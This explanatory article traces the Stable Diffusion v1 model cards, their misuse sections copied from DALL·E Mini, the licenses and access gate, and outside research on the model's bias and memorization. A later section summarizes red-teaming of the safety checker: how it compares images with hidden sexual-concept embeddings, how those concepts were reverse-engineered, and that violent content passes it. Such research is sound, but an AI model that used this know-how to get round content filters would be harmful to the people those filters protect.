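# The Stable Diffusion v1 Model Cards and Their Misuse Sections

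## What the cards are, and the research version of 10 August 2022

The Stable Diffusion v1 model cards are short documents that the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion published with it in August 2022. A model card is a file that accompanies a machine-learning model and describes its intended uses, excluded uses, training data, limitations and test results. Stable Diffusion v1 has one card in the code repository of CompVis, the university research group behind the model, and others on its download pages at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The cards contain a section headed "Misuse, Malicious Use, and Out-of-Scope Use", which lists things that nobody should do with the model.

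That section matters more for Stable Diffusion than for most image generators of 2022 because the developers released the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model at home, where no company can refuse a request. Stability AI, the startup that paid for the computing, restricted sexual and violent prompts on its own website, but the copy that people could run themselves would have no such restrictions, as The Decoder reported in *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). The rules for that copy were mostly just text in a document. In June 2026, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, on the download page of the earliest checkpoint (a saved set of weights), still had the misuse section of 2022, and the page listed 69,003 downloads in a month.

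Model cards are older than Stable Diffusion. In its guide *Model Cards*, Hugging Face asks developers to describe a model's intended uses and potential limitations, "including biases and ethical considerations", and for that part refers them to work that the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell published in 2018. Mitchell also helped write the card from which Stable Diffusion's misuse section comes.

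### The model and its makers

Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into a picture in three steps. A text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, converts the prompt into lists of numbers. A second network starts with a compressed image of random noise and gradually removes the noise, guided by the prompt's numbers. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. Compression reduces the computation needed to run the model, because a color image of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers and its compressed form holds 16,384, a forty-eighth as many. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2022) developed this method in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because training earlier diffusion models directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of processor time.

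Robin Rombach, of the Machine Vision and Learning group at LMU Munich (formerly the CompVis lab at Heidelberg University), and Patrick Esser, of the company Runway, led the work. Stability AI credited both in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* and said that the training had run on its cluster of 4,000 Nvidia A100 processors over the preceding month. The images came from LAION, a nonprofit that had compiled LAION-5B, a public index of about five billion image links with captions. EleutherAI, a research collective, supported the work, and Hugging Face hosted the weights.

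CompVis (2022) opened its Hugging Face repository and added the license file on 10 August 2022. The next day, Esser announced on Twitter that researchers could request the checkpoints. *README from CompVis/stable-diffusion*, the front page of the code repository, gave the reason for limiting access to researchers as "to prevent misuse and harm" and described the whole project as "an experiment in safe and community-driven publication". This limit applied to the weights, but by Stability AI's own count, more than 10,000 beta testers were already using the model to make 1.7 million images a day.

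Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's chief executive, expected abuse and did not see it as a reason to hold back. "A percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity," he said in remarks that The Decoder printed. He argued that wide access would let a large community build countermeasures, and that the net benefit would be immensely positive. The README is more cautious in tone, though its writers were working toward the same public release.

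### The first card

Rombach and Esser's *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* (2022) entered the CompVis repository with the code for the research version. Its account of uses begins with the statement that the model is "intended for research purposes only". The examples of research that follow include the safe deployment of risky models and the study of their biases, but also the "generation of artworks" and "applications in educational or creative tools". Few people would call these last two research, but an illustrator with research access could have cited them as permitted uses.

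The misuse section opens with a general rule that nobody should use the model to intentionally make or spread images that create "hostile or alienating environments for people". Rombach and Esser included any image that "people would foreseeably find disturbing, distressing, or offensive", along with content that spreads stereotypes. The rule therefore uses two standards, the user's intention and the viewer's predictable reaction, which can conflict. For example, someone who makes images of monsters for a horror novel intends no hostility but will foreseeably disturb people.

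The card then covers out-of-scope use in a single sentence. Rombach and Esser had not trained the model to give "factual or true representations of people or events", so using it for such content is beyond its abilities. This describes a limit on what the model can do, but offers little protection against deception, because a fake news photograph only has to look true.

The list of misuses follows. Rombach and Esser called it misuse to generate content "that is cruel to individuals", and gave eight examples:

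1. demeaning, dehumanizing or otherwise harmful depictions of people, or of "their environments, cultures, religions, etc.";
2. the intentional promotion of discriminatory content or harmful stereotypes;
3. the impersonation of people who have not consented to it;
4. "Sexual content without consent of the people who might see it";
5. misinformation and disinformation;
6. depictions of "egregious violence and gore";
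7. the sharing of copyrighted or licensed material against its terms of use;
8. the sharing of altered versions of such material, again against its terms of use.

The item on impersonation turns on the consent of the person depicted, but the item on sexual content turns on the consent of the viewer. A sexual image of a real woman who never agreed to it, shared among men who want to see it, therefore falls outside the item on sexual content. It would probably count as impersonation or as a demeaning depiction, but the card doesn't say so. None of the eight items mentions children. The two on copyright have no obvious connection with cruelty to individuals, so the heading fits only part of the list.

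Rombach and Esser were more specific about the limitations of their own model. It did not achieve "perfect photorealism" and could not render legible text. It had trouble with prompts that combine several objects, such as a red cube on top of a blue sphere. Faces and people "may not be generated properly". Prompts in other languages worked less well than English ones, and the compression step lost some detail. The last limitation was that the LAION-5B dataset "contains adult material", and the grammar leaves open whether the dataset or the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". Either way, this is the most consequential admission in the document, because companies would soon be building products on the model.

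In a short paragraph on bias, Rombach and Esser wrote that image generators can "reinforce or exacerbate social biases". They had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of LAION-2B(en), the English-language portion of LAION-5B, so images and text from communities that use other languages were probably underrepresented. As a result, "white and western cultures are often set as the default", and prompts in other languages gave significantly worse results.

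The card gives no measurements to support these statements. Its one evaluation concerns image quality. The developers took 10,000 random prompts from the 2017 validation set of COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and generated images at eight settings of the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. They then plotted the results to show how the checkpoints had improved on one another. The card also includes an estimate of carbon emissions, 11,250 kilograms from 150,000 hours of processor time. It gives no figures for how often the model produced images of white people when the prompt did not mention race, how often it produced unrequested sexual images, or how easily a user could make it do any of the eight things on the list.

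### Where the misuse section came from

Rombach and Esser borrowed the misuse section from the card of DALL·E Mini. They credit that card in a note above the section and write that the text "applies in the same way to Stable Diffusion v1". DALL·E Mini was an open-source attempt by the programmer Boris Dayma and others to reproduce OpenAI's first image generator, DALL·E. DALL·E Mini went viral in 2022, and Futurism's *That AI Image Generator Is Spitting Out Some Awfully Racist Stuff* (2022) was among the reports on its output.

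Its card had itself begun as a copy of OpenAI's card for DALL·E. Mitchell, posting as meg, proposed that draft in *Creating initial model card*. It listed only technical out-of-scope uses, high-fidelity image processing and image compression, and did not mention malicious use. Marissa, a colleague at Hugging Face, later proposed a much fuller text in *Update Model Card*, and Dayma accepted it. The version with the misuse section, Hugging Face's *DALL·E Mini Model Card*, names ten authors, including Dayma, Mitchell, Irene Solaiman and Sasha Luccioni. Of the ten, only Dayma is also listed as a developer of the model.

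Rombach and Esser, who wrote Stable Diffusion's card, were both developers of the model. This may matter because, according to Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template*, a complete card needs input from a developer, a project organizer and a "sociotechnic", someone who can analyze how technology and society affect each other over time, such as a lawyer, an ethicist or a rights advocate. The template is part of the *Model Card Guidebook* (2022) by Ozoani, Gerchick and Mitchell, who also worked on the DALL·E Mini card, so it shows how they thought a card should be written. Rombach and Esser were not obliged to follow it. But they copied their misuse section from the DALL·E Mini card, so they used the work of such a group without having the group examine Stable Diffusion.

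The copy is nearly exact. The eight items in the list of misuses stayed the same, but "This includes" became "This includes, but is not limited to". Rombach and Esser reworked other parts of the older card more freely, and they acknowledge this in the closing line of their own card by calling the whole text "based on" the older one.

| Subject | DALL·E Mini card | Stable Diffusion card |
|---|---|---|
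| Material from other language communities | "were not utilized" | "likely to be insufficiently accounted for" |
| White and Western culture | "asserted as a default" | "often set as the default" |
| Extent of the effect | "all output of the model" | "the overall output of the model" |
| Prompts in other languages | "observably lower quality" | "significantly worse" |
| Faces and people | "are not generated properly" | "may not be generated properly" |

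Most of the changes soften the claim, in some cases accurately. Part of Stable Diffusion's training data came from the full LAION-5B index, which includes languages other than English, and the model drew better faces than DALL·E Mini did.

The omissions are harder to defend. Hugging Face had put a content warning in capital letters over the bias section of the DALL·E Mini card, which reported findings from the authors' own analysis. The images could contain harmful stereotypes about protected classes and about social and occupational groups. People in the images tended to look white, and people of color were underrepresented. Some images showed power differences between white people and people of color, with the white people "in positions of privilege". Rombach and Esser kept the general remark about a white and Western default but left out the warning and the other findings.

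Leaving out the findings was defensible, because they came from looking at DALL·E Mini's pictures, and printing them in the card of a different model would have meant reporting tests that nobody had run on it. But the same objection applies to the remark about the white and Western default, which the card kept. Its writers could have given Stable Diffusion similar prompts and recorded the results. If they did this before 10 August, the card contains no record of it.

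The reply does not apply to the recommendations, which were advice and did not depend on which model had produced which picture. Hugging Face's authors had made three recommendations. Users should know about the biases and limitations. Developers should filter out potentially problematic content, for instance with automated models "that detect violence or pornography". Future work should aim for balanced representation, for instance through more diverse training data. The Stable Diffusion card included none of this advice. The point about violence matters in practice because the safety checker, the program that later examined Stable Diffusion's finished images, was built to catch only sexual images.

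The copied prohibitions still apply to Stable Diffusion. Impersonating someone without consent is wrong whichever program draws the picture, and in that sense the note's "applies in the same way" is correct. But the copied section doesn't show how likely or serious each misuse is with the new model. DALL·E Mini was trained on about 15 million images and could not draw a proper face, so its ban on impersonation had little practical effect. One of Stable Diffusion's training sets alone held 170 million images, and The Decoder noted within days that the model could produce pictures of prominent people, which OpenAI did not allow in DALL·E 2. The same ban now covered something users could do, and a section written for Stable Diffusion would have had reason to put impersonation first and explain it. The generic wording also helped the text spread further. Stanford CRFM (2024), a research center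 that collects companies' disclosures about their models, quotes a music generator's card that has the same opening paragraph with "music pieces" in place of "images".

### The research license

The misuse section on the DALL·E Mini card was advice. That model came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no list of forbidden uses, so ignoring the section didn't violate the license. Rombach gave the copied text a different status by changing the license of the CompVis repository. The repository had until then used the MIT license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The line-by-line record of the commit, in CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* (2022), shows that Rombach deleted the MIT license's grant of permission, kept its disclaimer of warranty, and added a few restrictive lines at the top.

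Those lines reserved all rights to the authors. Recipients could use the weights only for research and could not pass them on, "directly or indirectly", without the authors' explicit consent. They also could not distribute "harmful, offensive, dehumanizing content" made with the weights, or anything else of the kinds the card listed under "Misuse and Malicious Use". That last clause bound researchers who accepted the weights to the card's list, eight items that Dayma, Mitchell and their co-authors had written as guidance for users of another program.

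The card and the license differ in places. The card defines generating a cruel image as misuse, while the license prohibits distributing one, so a researcher who made such images but never shared them would have misused the model by the card's standard without breaking the license's rule on content. The reference also covers only the part of the card with the eight items, and leaves out the paragraph on hostile environments and the sentence on factual representation.

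The words "but is not limited to", which Rombach and Esser had added, do no harm in advice, where they only remind readers to use their judgment, but in a license they mean that nobody can tell from the text exactly what they have agreed not to distribute. Words such as "cruel" and "egregious", which neither document defines, add to the uncertainty. There was also no procedure for complaints and no clause on what would happen to someone who broke the terms, so the authors would have had to rely on whatever copyright or contract law gave them.

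In practice, the rule on redistribution probably did more to deter misuse than the rule on content. As long as people had to ask for the weights and were not allowed to pass them on, CompVis could know who had them, which is some deterrent even when the prohibited acts are vague. CompVis meant this arrangement to be temporary and, according to the README, was already preparing "a public release with a more permissive license". Twelve days later, Esser's *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (2022) deleted the research terms.

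## The public release: revised cards, a new license and an access gate, August to September 2022

On 22 August 2022, the model that CompVis had kept for researchers became available to everyone. Esser released it in one set of changes to the CompVis repository, adding the v1.4 checkpoint, replacing the research license with the permissive CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, and revising the README and the GitHub card, the single card that covers all the v1 checkpoints. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI asked people to use the model in an "ethical, moral, and legal manner" and referred them to the model card for "a full outline of the limitations".

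These documents contained three different positions on commercial use. The license permitted it. In the README, Esser confirmed this but advised, in bold type, against using the weights in services or products "without additional safety mechanisms and considerations", and called the weights "research artifacts". The GitHub card still had the line from 10 August that the model was for research only. Because only the license is binding, that line was now just advice, and the card's writers had contradicted it.

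Stability AI already had its own image-generation website, DreamStudio, and pointed readers to it in the announcement. The site was free to use on release day, although the programmer Simon Willison wrote that day that he couldn't tell how billing was supposed to work (Willison, 2022, *22nd August 2022*). The company's restrictions on DreamStudio prompts were arguably the kind of additional mechanism that Esser had in mind.

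CompVis's sample script for generating images also included two safeguards: the safety checker for sexual images and, new in this release, an invisible watermark. The script hid the text "StableDiffusionV1" in the pixels of every saved image so that software could later identify it as machine-made. The license doesn't require anyone to keep either safeguard, and a user who could edit the script could remove both.

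### Two new warnings in the GitHub card

Esser did not change the misuse section's wording but added two admissions elsewhere in the card. The first is about memorization, which is when a model reproduces a training image almost exactly. The developers had taken no extra steps to remove duplicate images from the dataset, and they had observed "some degree of memorization" of images that appeared in it more than once. The card links to a page for searching the training data, "to possibly assist" in detecting memorized images.

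This is relevant to the two misuse items about copyrighted material. A user could type an innocent prompt, receive a near-copy of a copyrighted photograph and share it unknowingly. Users have to check for near-copies themselves on the search page, and the card gives no figure for how often this happens.

In the second admission, the strongest sentence in any of the cards, Esser wrote that the model's biases were so severe "that viewer discretion must be advised irrespective of the input or its intent". Rombach and Esser had already acknowledged in the first card that the model had a white and Western default and gave worse results in languages other than English, but they hadn't warned viewers. The new warning applies to every prompt, including harmless ones. The misuse section can't solve this problem, because rules for users have little effect on demeaning pictures that nobody asked for.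 The warning doesn't help much either, since most people who see a generated image won't have read the card.

Esser also corrected the description of the training data. He replaced the first card's reference to the English-language LAION-2B(en) and its subsets with LAION-5B and its subsets, and wrote that the training was "primarily" on the English part.

### Four cards for four checkpoints

Each checkpoint also had its own card on its download page at Hugging Face. The cards describe the training as follows.

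| Checkpoint | Starting checkpoint | Training steps | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.1 | none | 237,000 at 256 × 256 pixels, then 194,000 at 512 × 512 | LAION-2B(en), then 170 million high-resolution images from LAION-5B |
| v1.2 | v1.1 | 515,000 at 512 × 512 | "laion-improved-aesthetics" |
| v1.3 | v1.2 | 195,000 at 512 × 512 | "laion-improved-aesthetics" |
| v1.4 | v1.2 | 225,000 at 512 × 512 | "laion-aesthetics v2 5+" |

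The v1.3 and v1.4 checkpoints come from separate training runs that both start from v1.2, although the numbering suggests that each checkpoint continues from the one before. In both runs, the developers withheld the caption from 10 percent of the training examples. This trained the model to generate images without a prompt as well as with one, and a program can compare the two results to strengthen the prompt's influence.

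The two runs probably also used the same images, although the table lists those images under different names. In the GitHub card, Esser replaced the older name with the newer one for v1.2 and v1.3 too. The developers had selected this subset with three filters: a minimum size of 512 by 512 pixels, a predicted attractiveness score above 5, and an estimated probability of a watermark below one half. None of the filters was meant to remove sexual or violent pictures.

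The misuse section, including the note that credits DALL·E Mini, is the same in all four cards: CompVis' v1.1 card, its *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, a Hugging Face user's copy of CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-2 Model Card*, and the hosting company DeepInfra's copy of CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*. All four also keep the research-only line. The copying was not very careful, since the training section of every card begins by describing "Stable Diffusion v1-4", even when the page is for another checkpoint.

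None of the four cards has the sentence about viewer discretion. They include the admission about memorization but not the correction to the training data, so they list LAION-2B(en) as the dataset and then describe training v1.1 on images from LAION-5B. Whoever prepared them probably worked from a draft older than the final GitHub card.

This put the most serious warning where fewer downloaders would see it. People got the weights from Hugging Face, and on 23 August a Hugging Face employee added download links directly to the card for the original-format v1.4 weights, according to the card's change history (Hugging Face, 2022). A user could read that whole page and download the model without learning that its makers thought every image needed a warning.

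The v1.4 card differs from the other three in having a section headed "Safety Module". A second change history from Hugging Face (2022) shows that Patrick von Platen and Nathan Lambert of Hugging Face added it on 30 August. According to this section, the model is intended to be used with the safety checker in Diffusers, Hugging Face's software library for running such models. The checker's list of blocked concepts is deliberately hidden, to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer.

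By the end of August, running v1.4 without the safety checker was outside the intended use stated in its card. The v1.3 card had no such statement, although v1.3 was trained from the same checkpoint and could presumably produce much the same images.

### The access gate

Before downloading the weights, visitors had to pass an access gate, a notice on the Hugging Face page with a checkbox labeled "I have read the License and agree with its terms". They also agreed that the model's authors could receive their email address and username. The first version of the notice introduced the license informally, as something "you have to be aware of before using" the model, followed by "don't worry you are just one click away!"

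On 23 August, Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the DALL·E Mini card, proposed sterner wording for the access gate (meg (2022), in *Updating gated access wording to be more serious about license*). Von Platen approved the change the same day, and a colleague merged it on 24 August. Mitchell's version dropped the reassurance, replaced "Summary of" the license with a statement of what the license "specifies", and named CompVis, instead of an unidentified "we", as the party claiming no rights in users' images.

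The three-point summary otherwise stayed the same, and its first point would have misled anyone who read the gate but skipped the license. It barred users from "deliberately" producing or sharing "illegal or harmful" content. But Attachment A, the license's list of forbidden uses, also covers some uses for their discriminatory effect, whatever the user intended, and it contains only specific prohibitions, not a general ban on harmful content.

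Hugging Face later removed the gate, probably by the start of December 2022. On 1 December a user asked how to accept the terms (Hawkinsss (2022), in *Request*), and another replied the next day that they couldn't find them either. This exchange alone is weak evidence, because people had trouble finding the button even while it existed. *Stable Diffusion with 🧨 Diffusers* (2022), Hugging Face's release-day tutorial, which it later updated, confirms the removal. Its instruction that users "need to accept the model license" is followed by a note that they no longer have to do so explicitly.

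The removal of the gate confused people. In *How do you accept the license?*, a long thread started by Bubbleelixir, users wrote dozens of posts about a button that was no longer there. Omar Sanseviero of Hugging Face explained that the gate was gone and added, "You still need to adhere to the license though." One user asked whether this meant "legally only" or whether another technical mechanism had replaced the checkbox, but nobody in the thread replied. Other users decided that creating an access token, a password for downloading files, amounted to accepting the license. In *Where can I accept the terms to use stable-diffusion-v1-5 ?*, a thread Gbcreate started about the later version 1.5, one person wanted the old step back because there was "No point in removing it."

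The gate did little to prevent misuse, since one click was enough to pass it and the license let anyone host a copy of the weights elsewhere. It was useful as a record. While it was in place, CompVis could obtain contact details for people who downloaded from its pages and evidence that they had agreed to the terms. Without the gate, someone accused of breaking the license could more plausibly claim never to have seen the terms.

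### How the license works

Esser based CreativeML OpenRAIL-M on the license terms of BLOOM, a language model by the research collaboration BigScience, which was developing such licenses with the RAIL (Responsible AI License) Initiative. These licenses generally grant nearly all the freedoms of an open-source license but forbid particular uses.

The license begins with its grants of rights. Paragraph 2 gives every user a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright license to reproduce the model, build on it and distribute it. Paragraph 3 does the same for patents, except that anyone who sues over patents in the model loses that permission. No matching clause ends the copyright license when a user does something forbidden. The grant is "subject to" the license's terms, so a licensor could argue that a forbidden use falls outside it, but the text doesn't state the consequence.

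Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the license extend the use restrictions to copies and modified versions of the model. Suppose a studio trains v1.4 further on its own drawings and offers the resulting model through a website. The studio may charge for access and write its own terms, but those terms must include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision. It must also tell its users about the restrictions, give them a copy of the license, mark the files it changed and keep the copyright notices. Under paragraph 5, it must require all its users to comply. Anyone who receives a copy of the studio's model and passes it on has the same duties.

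These duties also apply to derivatives, which include a new model trained on Stable Diffusion's output to perform similarly, even if it contains none of the original weights. The accompanying code is exempt from the duty to pass on the restrictions.

In paragraph 6 of the license, the licensor claims no rights in the output but makes users "accountable" for it and for its later uses, which must not break the license. These conditions make the terms stricter than CC0, a tool for giving up all copyright, which Willison had said covered the output. In later paragraphs, the licensor disclaims all warranties and, as far as the law allows, all liability.

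Paragraph 7 of the license reserves the licensor's right to restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise", update the model electronically and modify its output. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. These terms would make sense for a model that runs on a company's servers, but CompVis had no practical way to do any of this with weights on a private computer, which may not even have an internet connection.

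### The card's list and the license's list

The research license made the card's list of misuses binding on anyone who distributed images made with the weights. The new license is "informed by the model card", but its binding list is Attachment A, which has eleven items. The table compares these with the card's eight, with some rows combining two items.

| Subject | Misuse section of the card | Attachment A |
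|---|---|---|
| Demeaning people | Harmful depictions of people or their cultures | Defaming, disparaging or harassing others |
| Discrimination | Intentionally promoting discriminatory content or stereotypes | Two items, on protected characteristics and on social behavior or personality; both cover effects as well as intentions |
| Impersonation | Without the person's consent | No item |
| Sexual content | Without the viewers' consent | No item |
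| False information | All misinformation and disinformation | Only if verifiably false and meant to harm others |
| Violence and gore | If "egregious" | No item |
| Copyright | Two items, on sharing originals and altered versions against their terms | No item |
| Breaking any applicable law | No item | Forbidden |
| Exploiting or harming minors | No item | Forbidden |
| Personal information that can be used to harm someone | No item | Forbidden |
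| Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to distort behavior harmfully | No item | Forbidden |
| Fully automated decisions that affect legal rights | No item | Forbidden |
| Medical advice and interpretation of medical results | No item | Forbidden |
| Justice, law enforcement, immigration and asylum | No item | Forbidden |

The ban on breaking the law narrows some of the gaps. It covers copyright infringement, and sexual or violent images wherever they are illegal, so the rule depends on where the user lives. Someone objecting under the license to a sexual image of an adult made without that person's consent would have to treat it as harassment or defamation, or find a local law against it.

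Gore is the clearest case of a misuse that the license permits. Someone who makes extremely violent images for a horror film misuses the model by the card's standard, but breaks no rule in Attachment A if the images are legal and target nobody. Similarly, a convincing fake news photograph made as a joke is misinformation under the card, but the license forbids it only if the maker meant to harm someone.

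The license is stricter in other places, and some of its rules fit an image generator badly. It prohibits using the model to give medical advice, which hardly anyone would ask of Stable Diffusion. Its item on law enforcement gives "text profiling" as an example, which suits a language model like BLOOM much better than an image generator. Read literally, that item would also prohibit a police artist from using the model to sketch a suspect, though this may not have been intended.

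The lists' origins help explain the mismatch. Rombach and Esser took the card's list from the card of another image generator and the license's list from the license of a language model. The license improves on the card by banning harm to minors. But the card's list is mostly more relevant to pictures, and it stopped being binding on 22 August.

### Whether the license is open source

According to the license's preamble, generative models could change how artists work, and the drafters wanted people to be able to use and build on them freely. They were also concerned about misuse, both for ethical reasons and because of the models' technical limitations. A standard open-source license would have given the licensor no grounds to object to a harmful but legal use, while the research license had excluded most of the people who might benefit. The drafters therefore took the grant of rights from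 permissive open-source licenses and added restrictions for "very specific scenarios", so that the licensor could enforce the license if misuse occurred. They seem to have been satisfied with this reasoning, since the successor license of 24 November 2022, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *bigscience open rail m2*, opens with the same paragraphs.

The model was not open source by the usual definition, although Willison called it "completely open source" on release day and The Decoder had already used the label in a headline. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, does not accept licenses that restrict a program's use in a specific field, and Attachment A restricts uses in medicine, law enforcement and immigration by name. The drafters were more careful. They wrote that open-source licenses had inspired the grant of rights, and the access gate described the model as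 "open access".

The argument about labels also reflects a practical objection to use restrictions. Open-source licenses leave them out partly so that users don't have to ask whether their purpose is acceptable, or get a lawyer to interpret a word like "disparage". A law-abiding hospital or police department will read Attachment A and perhaps give up a harmless project, while someone who wants to harass a former partner probably won't read it and wouldn't be deterred if they did.

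The drafters would have to answer by pointing to enforcement, their stated purpose for the restrictions. A ban that fails to deter an abuser can still give the licensor a claim against that person, or against a company that sells the model without passing on the terms. This is a reasonable argument for the restrictions, but it only works if a licensor is willing to find violators and sue them.

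## Outside tests of the safety checker, the biases and memorization, from September 2022

Of the safeguards that came with Stable Diffusion, only the safety checker could stop a user from seeing an image. The research version of 10 August did not have it. Patrick von Platen of Hugging Face added it to the code three days before the public release, according to Rando, Paleka and colleagues in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). They examined the checker that September, and other researchers soon measured the model's biases and its copying of training images. The model cards had described both problems without numbers.

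### How the safety checker works

The checker uses only the finished image, not the prompt. CLIP's image encoder turns the image into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The program compares this list with 17 stored embeddings, which the developers made by running words and short phrases through CLIP's text encoder. CLIP gives similar embeddings to an image and to words that describe it, so a picture of a nude person should have an embedding close to that of the word "nude".

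The program measures closeness by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and is highest when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Each of the 17 concepts has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. The program blocks an image if its similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold.

Three more embeddings, the "special care" concepts, make the checker stricter. In the code that Hugging Face (2023) published, the program compares the image with these three first. A match adds 0.01 to the image's score on each of the 17 concepts, which has the same effect as lowering every threshold by 0.01, but it doesn't block the image by itself. The increase is still 0.01 if the image matches more than one of the three.

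Suppose, with invented similarities, that an image scores 0.185 on a concept with a threshold of 0.19. The difference is −0.005, and the program blocks only images with a result above zero, so this one passes. Now suppose that the image also scores 0.21 on a special care concept with a threshold of 0.20. The program adds 0.01, the result rises to 0.005, and the user gets a black rectangle. (Rando and colleagues explain this correctly in their main text, but the step-by-step version in their appendix has it backwards and adds the 0.01 when there is no match.)

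Hugging Face's earlier version of the code displayed the black rectangle with a message suggesting another prompt or random seed. According to a comment in the code, raising the adjustment strengthens the filter but also blocks more harmless images.

### What the v1.4 card disclosed

Nathan Lambert's "Safety Module" section in the v1.4 card describes this mechanism loosely. Lambert, posting as natolambert in *Add safety module functionality to readme*, wrote that the checker compares "the class probability of harmful concepts" in the embedding space of CLIP's text model. But the program computes no probabilities, and the image's embedding comes from CLIP's image encoder. Lambert's "hand-engineered weight" for each concept is a threshold that the program subtracts. The section doesn't mention the special care concepts.

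Programmers could correct most of this by reading the public code. The word "harmful" was more misleading, because no one could learn from the code what the 17 lists of numbers stood for. Someone who had read the misuse section's mention of "egregious violence and gore" could reasonably have expected the checker to look for gore.

In the discussion of the change, natolambert asked colleagues to point out any mistakes, and von Platen merged the text unchanged. A reader then asked for "broad hints what is detected besides nudity", since some people would want to be sure the filter caught certain things and others would want to know whether it hid too much. Another participant referred the question to Margaret Mitchell and one other person, and the discussion ends there.

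### What the checker covers

The checker detected only nudity and sex. Rando and colleagues found this by running words from public lists through the checker's CLIP model and looking for embeddings that matched the stored ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and came close on the other two. The search took about a minute on a processor that anyone could rent for less than a dollar. After publishing, they learned that the concepts were already public in plain text, in a LAION repository that the Stable Diffusion developers had not linked to. By October, hiding the concepts had therefore failed to hinder reverse-engineering, which was the purpose Lambert had given in the card.

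All 17 concepts are sexual. Rando and colleagues also generated violent images, including some of children, and the checker blocked none of them. Rombach and Esser had dropped the DALL·E Mini card's advice to filter out violence. Their card prohibited gore, but the software did nothing to stop it, and none of the cards warned users about this. The same was true of impersonation, because the checker did not restrict realistic pictures of real people.

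The checker went further than the misuse section by including concepts about children, whom the section doesn't mention. All three special care concepts refer to children, as does one of the 17 blocked concepts. But this extra strictness applies only to sexual images, and users can evade the filter even for those.

The checker also blocks harmless images. When Rando and colleagues asked for Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 results, although none was explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". One prompt and a handful of images are too small a test to establish the overall error rate, but they show that the filter can treat people differently for no good reason. The checker also blocked a picture of dolphins for the machine-learning engineer Vicki Boykis (*Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety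 filter*, 2022), who could only guess that the image's embedding was too close to one of the sexual terms.

Rando and colleagues shared their findings with the developers, who agreed that the filter was far from perfect. The developers said they had hidden the concepts to minimize users' exposure to explicit content. The card gives a different reason, and the developers' reason is a weak one for leaving out the filter's scope. The card could have stated that the checker covers only sexual images without exposing anyone to explicit content, and people building products would then have known that they needed a separate filter for violence.

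The checker had no model card of its own in September 2022. It later received one, CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, which also credits Ezi Ozoani and the Hugging Face team. Most of its fields, including those for training data, test data and results, contain only "More information needed". The card gives no figure for how many sexual images the checker misses or how many harmless ones it blocks.

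### How often v1.4 produced disturbing images

Without a safety checker, v1.4 often produced disturbing images, at least for prompts on dark subjects. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues searched Lexica, a website of prompts and images, for 26 terms related to seven kinds of inappropriate content, and collected 4,703 prompts that users had written for Stable Diffusion. They generated ten images for each prompt with all safety measures off, then ran two automatic classifiers on the images, one for inappropriate content in general and one for nudity.

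The classifiers flagged 39 percent of the images. The rate was highest for shocking images, at 52 percent, followed by violence at 43 percent, hate and self-harm at 40 percent each, sexual content at 35 percent, and harassment and illegal activity at 34 percent each. A program that rates the toxicity of text marked only 1.5 percent of the prompts as toxic, so blocking bad words in prompts would have prevented few of these images.

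The 39 percent applies to prompts that Schramowski and colleagues had searched for as likely to give such results, not to ordinary use. They put the classifiers' false positive rate at about 9 percent, so the figure is somewhat too high even for these prompts, and the corrected share is roughly three images in ten. The safety checker would have been little help with most categories, because it checks only for sexual content.

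The test supports Esser's warning about viewer discretion, which only the GitHub card contained. Some services did not use the safety checker that came with the model. Schramowski and colleagues tried Lexica's own image generator with examples they knew the safety checker would withhold, and Lexica produced them, apparently without restriction.

### The bias paragraph

Researchers soon measured the white and Western default that Rombach and Esser had described. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) tested the CompVis model with simple prompts for a photo of someone's face. They generated 100 images for each of ten descriptions, such as "an attractive person", and ten occupations.

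They compared the output for occupations with the US workforce. An automatic classifier labeled 99 percent of the generated software developers as white, although only 56 percent of American software developers identify as white. It labeled every generated flight attendant as female, although women are only a slight majority in that occupation. The model therefore exaggerated real differences, in some cases producing no images classified as the minority group.

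Some of the other results fit the card's warning. The prompt "front door" produced a North American-looking door, and prompts for attractive people tended to produce pale skin, blue eyes or long, straight hair. But prompts for a poor person, a thug or a person stealing produced faces with dark skin. "Default" is too mild a word for this pattern, because the model was associating race with poverty and crime. Careful prompting didn't reliably help. A request for an Ethiopian man with his car produced a scene of poverty, and adding "wealthy" to similar prompts did not always change the result.

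Bianchi and colleagues deliberately chose striking examples to draw attention to the harm, so their figures show how bad the bias can be, not how common it is. Sasha Luccioni and Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on the DALL·E Mini card, co-wrote a larger study with Akiki and others. *Stable Bias* (2023) analyzed more than 96,000 images from v1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2, and found that they overrepresented white people and men. It also noted that this bias is hard to measure because the people in generated images are fictional, so they have no gender or ethnicity for a classifier to get right.

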